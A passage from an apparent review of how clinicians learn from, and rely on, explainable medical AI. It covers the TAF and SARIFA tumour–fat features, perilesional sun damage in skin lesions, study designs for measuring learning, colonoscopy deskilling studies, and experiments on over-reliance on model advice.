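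Cluster 122, another of the ten, is a warning about the method. The pathologists described it as out-of-focus regions containing mostly low-grade tumour. Its patches had an average score of −0.86, the second lowest of the ten, so the model associated them with a better outlook. This may be because the tumour in them was low-grade. Blur may also hide the signs of an aggressive cancer, or blurred slides may have been more common among patients who happened to live longer. In the regression, the cluster's link with the score was significant in the first validation set but not in the later cases (p = 0.187).

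The same statistical rule had selected clusters 72 and 122, and only a person looking at the patches could tell that one showed a fault in the images. A team that skipped the expert review and taught doctors whatever best explained the score could teach them to treat poor focus in a slide as a reassuring sign.

### Teaching the pattern from patches

Five members of the research team, two of them anatomic pathologists, then tried to learn TAF. They first studied 50 patches from the cluster. Half were the patches closest to the cluster's centre, which show the pattern most clearly, and the rest were a random sample to show how much the cluster varies. Next they classified 50 practice patches and received the correct answers. The test used 200 new patches, 100 of them from the cluster.

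The two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the other three people got 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Guessing would have given 50%. The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches. Five people are too few for a comparison between the groups, but medical training wasn't necessary, which fits with the task, matching images by appearance.

A "correct" answer here means one that agrees with the clustering algorithm, so the test shows that people can learn what the algorithm grouped together, but it shows nothing about patients. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because half of its patches contained TAF. If only 200 of the 10,000 tumour patches in a set of slides showed TAF, someone who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of patch would find 180 of the 200 but also wrongly mark 980 others, so about five in six marked patches would be mistakes. A pathologist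 scoring a whole case has to cope with this and also decide how much TAF is enough to matter.

Wulczyn and colleagues did all of this explanatory work after applying the model to the validation cases, and they call it exploratory. They also found and tested TAF in patients from a single institution. Finding out whether the feature was real required testing it in new patients elsewhere.

### Scoring new patients with a microscope

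L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested TAF on 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, scored the cases. To prepare, they studied and discussed the example patches from Graz, looked at further images of TAF at several magnifications, and scored archived cases from their own hospital to agree on what counted as TAF.

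They then examined every slide that contained tumour, working separately and without knowing the patients' outcomes. They viewed the glass slides under a microscope, with no help from the model. They rated TAF in each case as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread, then resolved disagreements together.

The two pathologists gave the same rating in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80). This agreement compares well with that for signs pathologists have used for years. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer invading the vessels on ordinary stained slides, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge.

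The pathologists found TAF in 120 patients. For the main survival analysis, the researchers had decided in advance to count TAF as present only if it was multifocal or widespread, so the 26 patients with unifocal TAF went into the comparison group with the 138 who had none. The table gives hazard ratios adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% confidence intervals.

| TAF rating | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
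|---|---|---|---|
| *Main analysis: compared with absent or unifocal* | | | |
| Multifocal or widespread | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| *By amount: compared with absent* | | | |
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

In the main analysis, patients with TAF had a significantly higher rate of death from any cause (p = 0.02). The difference in deaths from the cancer itself, the outcome the original model had learned to predict, was not significant (p = 0.07). Only 36 of the 123 deaths were recorded as cancer deaths, so the study had little power to detect a difference in that outcome. L'Imperio and colleagues also warn that the hospital's records may have missed some cancer deaths.

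When the researchers compared patients by amount of TAF, widespread TAF predicted both outcomes. It still did after they adjusted for age, sex, grade and several other features, although the result for death from the cancer was only just significant (hazard ratio 2.19, p = 0.047). The table fits a threshold better than the quantity-dependent link between TAF and survival that the researchers describe, because patients with unifocal or multifocal TAF did no worse than patients with none. However, these two groups were small, and their confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect.

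### What two trained readers can show

In the Monza study, two specialists working without the model applied a pattern that came from a neural network, and their scores were associated with survival among patients at a new hospital. This is a strong result for a feature that began as number 72 of 200 clusters. Wulczyn and Liu believe it is the first demonstration of medical experts learning a new prognostic feature from machine learning.

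It is much weaker evidence that the teaching worked. Nobody tested the pathologists before they saw the examples, and no pathologists without this training scored the same slides. An experienced pathologist given only the phrase "tumour cells next to fat" might have done just as well. If so, the useful product of the procedure was a short description, and the example patches added little. This could be tested by comparing three groups, one given the examples, one given only the description and one given neither.

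Two readers are also too few to show how much pathologists in general would agree. These two worked and trained together and aligned their standards before they started, which should raise their kappa. Both also co-wrote the study, which Google partly funded and helped to design and analyse. L'Imperio and colleagues acknowledge that they used few readers and a single hospital, and say that pathologists would need agreed scoring rules before using TAF in practice.

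### The pattern that pathologists found on their own

In 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published TAF, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar feature that they had found by looking through a microscope. They called it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, somewhere along its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

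Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two features. The team included people from both the Augsburg group and the TAF project. They checked the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published against the definition of SARIFA:

- Of the 25 TAF patches closest to the centre of the cluster, all 25 showed SARIFA.
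- Of all 175 TAF patches, 117 did (67%).
- Of the 125 patches from outside the cluster, none did.

In most of the TAF patches that didn't qualify, a strip of other tissue separated the tumour from nearby fat. Some showed only mucus touching the fat, and a few contained inflammatory cells or clumps of nerve cells that resemble cancer. The cluster thus corresponds to a looser version of the human definition, with some errors. The pathologists in Monza may have learned something closer to SARIFA than to the cluster, since six of the seven supplementary images that guided their training showed direct contact.

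The difference may matter for patients. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 colorectal cancers without SARIFA from the public Cancer Genome Atlas and found TAF in 45. Patients with TAF did not have significantly worse survival than the rest, which suggests that direct contact with fat accounts for most of the risk. The evidence is weak because the groups were small, most tumours had only one slide, and overall survival tended to be worse with TAF (p = 0.22).

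If direct contact does carry the risk, pathologists can improve on the feature they extract from a model. A clustering algorithm is unlikely to separate "touching" from "nearby", because the two look almost the same. A pathologist can see the difference, has a biological reason to suspect that it matters, and can write it into a definition that others can apply.

There is now much more evidence for SARIFA than for TAF. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from eight groups of patients. SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (5,932 patients, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01) and 1.53 for death from any cause (4,545 patients, 1.39 to 1.68). Each underlying estimate was adjusted for other known risk factors, though not the same ones in every study.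 Kappas for agreement between pathologists ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The proposed new name, tumour–adipocyte contact, describes what the pathologist should look for.

All of these studies looked back at past patients, and the meta-analysis calls for trials and other studies that follow new patients. Two of its four authors belong to the group that proposed SARIFA. Its results are also hard to reconcile with those from Monza. A single point of contact makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, and SARIFA status predicts survival in thousands of patients, yet unifocal TAF carried no visible extra risk. Only 26 Monza patients had unifocal TAF, and TAF doesn't require contact, so either could explain the discrepancy.

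*The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that another network, which Foersch and colleagues built to predict prognosis and response to treatment, also unexpectedly highlighted fat cells close to tumour cells. But a model by Tsai and colleagues, which the 2024 comparison cites, relied more on connective tissue.

Human experts working independently found SARIFA, which is nearly the same sign as TAF, so TAF is very unlikely to be a quirk of the Graz slides. They did this without a neural network, so the model deserves less credit for the discovery. Its advantage was that it searched without a hypothesis and ranked what it found, which could help most with signs that no pathologist is already investigating. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning that had entered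 routine practice.

### Sun-damaged skin around a lesion

Teachers can also use an explanation to find out which existing knowledge their students lack. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) did this in one part of *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, which mainly compared ways of presenting a model's output to doctors, including similar-case retrieval. Their network sorted close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. One diagnosis, which they call pigmented actinic keratoses, covered early skin cancers and precancerous lesions. People often misclassify these lesions, and the network did better on them than human experts did.

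To find out why, the researchers made Grad-CAM heat maps and used hand-drawn outlines to separate each lesion from the skin around it. They divided the average heat-map value of the surrounding skin by that of the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it predicted anything else. The lesion had the higher average in both cases, but the surrounding skin had relatively more influence on predictions of actinic keratosis.

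The researchers used medical knowledge to interpret the difference. Long-term exposure to ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is damaged too, while the skin around other lesions may not be. The researchers suspected people miss this damage because they concentrate on the lesion. Background skin can also contain spurious signals, and a heat map alone can't rule that out.

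The network drew attention to a sign that specialists already knew but teachers could emphasize more. Three of the researchers, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, had described it in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018), the paper that introduced the network's training images. They wrote that severe sun damage usually surrounds these lesions, except when a papillomavirus has caused Bowen's disease (one of the conditions in the category).

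To test this, the researchers gave fourth-year medical students a 30-minute introduction to examining skin lesions and asked them to diagnose 25 photographs. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and the students diagnosed the same photographs again. Among the 189 students in the analysis, correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

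The study had no control group, and the students assessed the same photographs again immediately, so familiarity might explain some of the gain. They had also just heard the lecturer name actinic keratosis, which could have led them to choose that diagnosis more often regardless of what they saw. In that case, they would recognise more real cases but also mistake more of the other lesions for actinic keratosis.

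Tschandl and colleagues report correct answers but not false positives, so their figures allow only a partial check on whether students overdiagnosed actinic keratosis. Six of the 25 photographs showed actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease. If every student answered every question, accuracy on the other 19 must have risen from about 62.4% to about 62.8%. Familiarity should have improved these answers too, but apparently it did not. The students also did not change many correct diagnoses to actinic keratosis, unless improvements in other answers offset those losses.

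False positives could still have risen among the lesions that students were already getting wrong. A student who first mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole and then called it an actinic keratosis would be wrong both times, so the score would stay the same. Melanomas also grow on sun-damaged skin, and the test included only three. To find out, researchers would need to count how often students misdiagnosed other lesions as actinic keratosis before and after the lecture, preferably in new photographs that include many other lesions on sun-damaged skin.

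Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler returned to the cue a year later with Weber and Sinz. *Perilesional Sun Damage as a Diagnostic Clue for Pigmented Actinic Keratosis and Bowen's Disease* (Weber et al., 2021) proposes it as a diagnostic sign for both conditions.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

TAF and sun damage are easy to describe. The features that reveal a person's sex in photographs of the retina are harder to describe, because networks can predict sex from these photographs but eye doctors don't know how. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network that did this with an AUC of 0.93. It correctly identified the sex in 78.6% of 252 photographs from a different source, a London eye hospital.

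The task has no medical use, since doctors can ask the patient. That also makes it suitable for a teaching experiment, because the right answer is known for every photograph and no doctor has already learned the signs. If people score above chance on new photographs after a lesson, prior expertise is an unlikely explanation. Delavari and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people to make this distinction.

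It is hard to find something to teach. Korot and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the optic nerve and the main blood vessels. Their network was also less accurate when disease affected the fovea, the centre of sharp vision (69.4% correct, compared with 85.4% in other eyes), so that area probably matters too. But a student would also need to know what to look for in these places. Yamashita and colleagues had earlier used features that people can measure, such as the angles of the blood vessels, and reached an AUC of 0.78. They had only 111 photographs, mostly of young adults, so the comparison with the network's 0.93 is rough. Korot and colleagues suspect that the network combines many variations too small for people to see. If so, students who learned every sign that can be named would still be less accurate than the network.

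## Testing whether doctors have learned or are only being assisted

The medical students who looked for sun damage and the pathologists who scored TAF had no model during the test, so their scores reflect what they could do themselves. Other studies test doctors only while they can see the model's output. A higher score then shows that doctors do better with the model than alone, but not how they would do if the hospital later switched it off.

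In *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* (2022), Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues asked 27 examiners to look for heart defects in 40 ultrasound videos of fetuses. The examiners first worked alone, then assessed the same videos with a chart and an abnormality score from a neural network. The average AUC of the nine residents rose from 0.616 to 0.748. But the network's score alone had an AUC of about 0.86, so a resident could have improved by following it without learning anything about fetal hearts. To test for learning, the researchers would have had to take the chart away and show the residents new videos.

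### A design that separates learning from assistance

A study of learning needs five things:

1. An unaided test at the start, which shows how much the doctors already know.
2. Random assignment to teaching or to a comparison group, so that the groups differ only by chance.
3. An unaided test afterwards on new cases, because doctors may remember the old ones. If half the doctors take test A first and test B second, and the others do the reverse, a difference in difficulty cannot pass for learning.
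4. A repeat of the unaided test weeks later, again with new cases, to see whether the learning lasts.
5. A group that studies the same cases with the correct diagnoses but no explanations.

Suppose researchers randomly assign doctors to work with a model or to take a lesson based on its explanations. Both groups score 60% at the start. The assisted doctors score 78% while using the model, but four weeks later they score 61% without it. The taught doctors score 70% unaided then.

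| Comparison | Scores | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted doctors: alone at the start, then with the model | 60% and 78% | The model helps while it is available |
| Assisted doctors: alone at the start, then alone after four weeks | 60% and 61% | They learned almost nothing that lasted |
| Taught doctors: alone at the start, then alone after four weeks | 60% and 70% | They improved, though practice may explain part of the gain |
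| Taught and assisted doctors, both alone after four weeks | 70% and 61% | The lesson taught 9 points more than working with the model did |
| Assisted doctors with the model, taught doctors alone | 78% and 70% | Assistance gives the better results while the model is running |

Without the final test, the assisted doctors would have seemed to improve more. Their 78% is still useful to a hospital that will always have the model, provided the model keeps working as well on that hospital's patients.

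These scores do not show whether the explanations helped, since doctors also learn by practising on cases and finding out the right answers, so the design needs the group given diagnoses only. The explanations added 1 point if that group scored 69% after four weeks, but 8 points if it scored 62%.

The study also needs enough doctors and cases. For one doctor who is right 60% of the time, the standard error on a 50-case test is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point rise could easily be chance. Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity separately to check for the kind of overdiagnosis that the sun-damage study could not rule out.

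### Teaching with labels and with heat maps

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues used several parts of this design. They recruited online crowd workers and randomly assigned them to one of three subjects and one of four teaching methods, with about 40 people per combination. The medical subject was retinal scans, which workers classified as normal, showing swelling at the centre of the retina, or showing fluid under the retina. Each person guessed the category of 20 images, with feedback after each guess, then classified 20 new images without feedback.

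As feedback, some people saw only the correct label. Others also saw a neural network's heat map for the correct category, which flashed on and off over the image. The teaching images were chosen either at random or by an algorithm. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on the new images.

| Teaching method | Butterflies (5 species) | Retinal scans (3 categories) | Chinese characters (3) |
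|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2 | 51.1 | 47.1 |
| Random images, labels and heat maps | 67.3 | 62.6 | 58.9 |
| Selected images, labels only | 65.0 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| Selected images, labels and heat maps | 68.3 | 72.4 | 46.4 |

The largest difference for the retinal scans, between 51.1% and 72.4%, reflects both heat maps and image selection. Comparing the two groups that saw random images better isolates the effect of heat maps, which added about 12 points for both retinal scans and Chinese characters but only 2 for butterflies. Selecting the scans without adding heat maps helped slightly more than adding heat maps to random scans. When teaching from representative cases, choosing the cases carefully therefore matters as much as choosing the explanations carefully.

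The selection algorithm treats a learner as someone who follows one rule at a time and may switch after a mistake. When a rule gives the wrong answer for a teaching image, the algorithm multiplies the rule's weight by 1 / (1 + e^(αs)), where s is the rule's confidence in its wrong answer and α reflects how consistently learners follow their rules. With α = 0.5, as in the experiment, a wrong answer with s = 2 cuts the weight to 27% of its previous value. The algorithm picks the image that should reduce the learner's errors most. The version with heat maps also favours typical images and heat maps with small, sharply defined regions.

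This failed for the Chinese characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspect that the fourth teaching image, which was so unusual that most learners got it wrong, misled learners about the whole category. They then replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on how people grouped the characters, and rated the clarity of the heat maps by hand. Learners' scores rose from 46.4% to 65.4%. A teaching set chosen from a network's embeddings may therefore not suit students well.

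Random assignment makes up for the lack of a test at the start, but nobody tested the learners again later. The study also taught known diagnoses to people with no medical training, so it gives no direct evidence about teaching new signs to specialists.

### Learning while working with a model

Doctors might also learn incidentally from a model's explanations, while doing their ordinary work. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* Participants chose which of two meals had more of a certain nutrient. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Three questions tested each fact, one before any help, one with help, and one afterwards without it. The researchers shuffled the questions so that differences in difficulty would not distort the results.

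They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. When scores rise, this is:

(after − before) / (1 − before)

On this scale, the taught doctors in the example above, who went from 60% to 70%, would score 0.25. The table shows results from three separate experiments, each with 221 to 268 people. In each, participants also answered some questions for which they were told only whether they were right.

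| What participants saw from the simulated AI | Gain with help | Gain afterwards, unaided | Unaided gain after right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after answering alone | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs improved people's choices while they had the help. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback did, and a replication with new participants confirmed this. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who see the answer can act on it without thinking about the reason. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to work out which meal to choose.

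Answering first did not help people learn, so this experiment gives hospitals no reason to expect radiologists to learn more by reading a scan before seeing the model's opinion. That practice may have other benefits. The evidence for hiding the recommendation is also limited, because the simulated AI was always right and arrows on the explanation-only screens drew attention to the explanation instead of the answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking also learned more from the explanation-only design than others (0.388 compared with 0.255).

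Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found a way to teach people without hiding the AI's recommendation (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*). Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, depending on their group, and then five more alone.

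Most explanations list the reasons for the recommended choice. Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on laypeople's answers to predict a participant's likely mistake, then explained why the recommendation was better than that choice. In one example, a 62-year-old character named Natalie wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program suggests pilates, notes that many people would choose resistance training, and explains that pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out the reasons that apply to both exercises.

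After adjusting for the first test, people who had worked without AI got 32% of the final questions right. Those who had seen ordinary explanations got 39%, which was not significantly better. Those who had seen their likely mistake explained got 47%, significantly more than either of those groups. People who had seen the program's suggestion compared with a random alternative got 41%, and the 6-point gap between them and the likely-mistake group was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Much of the benefit might therefore come from comparing any two options.

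Gajos and Mamykina's explanations also contrasted two options, yet people who saw them with a recommendation learned little. Buçinca's participants may have learned more because the explanations addressed a plausible mistake, or because they saw the same few principles across 14 questions instead of seeing each fact once with help. A medical version could explain why a skin lesion is an actinic keratosis rather than the condition doctors most often mistake it for. Developers could train the model that predicts likely mistakes on past misdiagnoses.

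Buçinca's participants also rated how competent they felt, and these ratings did not correlate with how much they had learned. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors' own reports to find out whether a tool teaches them.

### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves

The experiment closest to teaching doctors a new sign comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, and showed these ideas to four grandmasters.

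In their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers represented each idea as a direction in AlphaZero's embeddings. They looked for the simplest direction that fitted the sequences of moves AlphaZero considered, meaning the one whose numbers had the smallest sum of absolute values. They kept ideas that contained information absent from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. They then picked positions that illustrated each idea well. In one, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's position, then retreats it.

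Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers did not define the ideas in words, so the grandmasters had to infer them from the examples. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, so they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before.

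All four grandmasters improved on unfamiliar positions without help, which is impressive for players this strong. But the preprint describes no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned that the answer was usually a move human players would distrust. Testing them on puzzles based on ideas they had not studied could check this, because a general habit of choosing strange moves would improve those scores too.

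The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Some grandmasters considered that move in the final test but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. Doctors may likewise recognise a new sign but still give more weight to the signs they learned in training.

### What carries over to medicine

Most of these experiments used laypeople making choices with no consequences, and none included a delayed test. Gajos and Mamykina note that experts making important decisions may think harder about an explanation. Experts may also learn less because they already know most of what it contains. The size of the gains is therefore weak evidence of how much doctors would learn.

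Medicine also has no established answers against which to check a new sign. A nutrition expert can confirm that avocados are fatty, and AlphaZero's moves are a reasonable standard in chess because it plays far better than any grandmaster. But a diagnostic model may be relying on a spurious signal, so researchers should score the final test against biopsies, confirmed diagnoses or patients' later outcomes rather than the model's output.

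The methods are worth trying with doctors. A hospital could hide the model's recommendation during training sessions, or choose cases based on common mistakes. The results also justify testing doctors without help, because people in both the nutrition and exercise experiments made better choices with help that taught them little.

### Losing skill through assistance

Assistance could also leave doctors worse at working alone. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accounting staff discovered they had lost skills when their employer discontinued a system they had used for years. The strongest medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the live video. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may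 become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

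In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They regarded it as a real change in behaviour. The drop was largest in the centres that started with the highest detection rates. Chance may explain part of that pattern, since a centre with an unusually high rate over three months will tend to have a lower one afterwards, but it would not explain why the overall rate fell.

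The study's main weakness is that it compared two periods without a group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the patients, the season or other trends could have changed the detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. A heavier workload might have left doctors more tired or given them less time for each patient.

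A newer trial from Norway found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

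| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept over half of their gain. But the three who had found polyps most often at the start performed 71% of this group's colonoscopies in the last period, up from 41% in the first. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). As with the assisted doctors in the invented example, the software had helped these doctors, but there was no clear sign that it had taught them.

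However, the estimate is uncertain. The starting rate was 31.9%, and the interval for the final rate runs from about 27% to about 39%. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The estimate also does not adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last period and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely to be found. There was no comparison group, and less experienced doctors might have improved over the study period without the software. The doctors could therefore have lost some skill even if their score did not change.

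Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, citing an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker might search less actively when the software is off, then recover the habit once they stop using it altogether. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

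Early training could have a different effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

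Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for several months. Both groups would take unaided tests before, during and after that period. If the assisted doctors did worse during the period but recovered afterwards, the software probably changed how they search. If they still did worse months later, they probably lost skill. A third group that used the software but also practised regularly without it would show whether such practice prevents the loss.

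## Whether explanations help doctors catch a model's errors

In most experiments so far, explanations have done little to help doctors spot a model's errors. Many tools show an explanation beside each prediction so that doctors can accept good advice and reject bad advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged this by asking developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

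### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. To measure these, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong predictions. They also need a group of doctors who see predictions without explanations, because a prediction alone can change a doctor's mind.

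Suppose doctors diagnose 100 patients with a model that is right about 80 of them. The table gives invented numbers of correct diagnoses.

| What the doctors see | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Prediction only | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Prediction and an informative explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 |

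With the persuasive explanation, doctors get only half as many diagnoses right when the model is wrong, but the total number of correct diagnoses doesn't show this harm. It would show the harm clearly at a hospital where a spurious signal failed and the model was right about only 50 patients. At the same rates, doctors with the persuasive explanation would average 57.5 correct diagnoses there, compared with 62.5 if they worked alone.

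Some studies can't detect over-reliance because they include no wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians advice that was always correct, so a physician who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66%, while the radiologists' gain of 3.41% was not significant.

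When the answer is a number, advice can be wrong but still better than the doctor's own estimate. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore count reliance as appropriate if the doctor relies on the model when its estimate is the better of the two, or doesn't when it is the worse. They also measure how far the doctor moves towards the model:

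weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first estimates that a pregnancy has lasted 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 210, and settles on 205. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the doctor's estimate moved halfway to the model's. Moving towards the model was appropriate if the true figure is 212, but was over-reliance if it is 198.

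### Similar cases and prototypes

Tschandl and colleagues, whose skin cancer study also included the lesson on sun damage, tested similar-case retrieval with 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The raters diagnosed images unaided and then again with one type of support. Seeing the network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

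Similar images with known diagnoses brought no improvement. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds on them, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and enlarged fewer of them as the test went on. But the raters saw these images instead of a prediction and had to work out the diagnosis from them. The result is therefore a reason not to replace predictions with similar cases, though it provides little evidence about whether similar cases help doctors check a prediction they can already see.

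The researchers also tested wrong advice by altering the probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis ranked first. The 155 raters had a median gain of 9.5% with the normal output and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output. Even the most experienced group was susceptible. Confidence gave some protection, since experts who disagreed with the normal output changed their diagnosis 29.8% of the time if they had been confident and 53.9% if they had not. The raters saw no explanations in this part of the study, which left open whether explanations would have reduced the harm.

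Nicolson and colleagues tested their prototype-based network, which estimates the length of a pregnancy from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician made the same estimate for 65 images, first from the image alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its explanations (prototypes and heat maps) as well.

| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
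|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The explanations significantly increased the clinicians' confidence but did not significantly change their error or appropriate reliance. The effects varied widely between participants. One participant agreed with the network on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out such a link.

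The network's average error was 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied its estimates. They had not been trained to judge age by eye, since sonographers normally take measurements. This probably made it harder for them to recognise a bad estimate, and doctors working on a familiar task might get more from the same explanation.

Yan, Liang and colleagues studied a more familiar task in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound diagnosis* (2024). Their network, MUP-Net, compares three types of ultrasound image with prototypes from lesions that a biopsy had confirmed as benign or malignant. It shows radiologists a probability of cancer and six scores, each giving the contribution of one prototype. Its AUC on the test images was 0.902. In the reader study, nine radiologists assessed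 60 benign and 60 malignant lesions.

Yan and colleagues report that junior radiologists tended to do better with MUP-Net and that senior radiologists became more confident. Greater confidence helps only if radiologists gain it mainly when they are right, and Nicolson's participants also became more confident without becoming significantly more accurate. The prototypes might also limit what radiologists can learn from the explanations. Yan and colleagues excluded lesions of intermediate suspicion so that every prototype would be a clear example. Radiologists therefore have no borderline prototype to compare with a borderline lesion, where errors are probably most common.

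### Named features and written reasons

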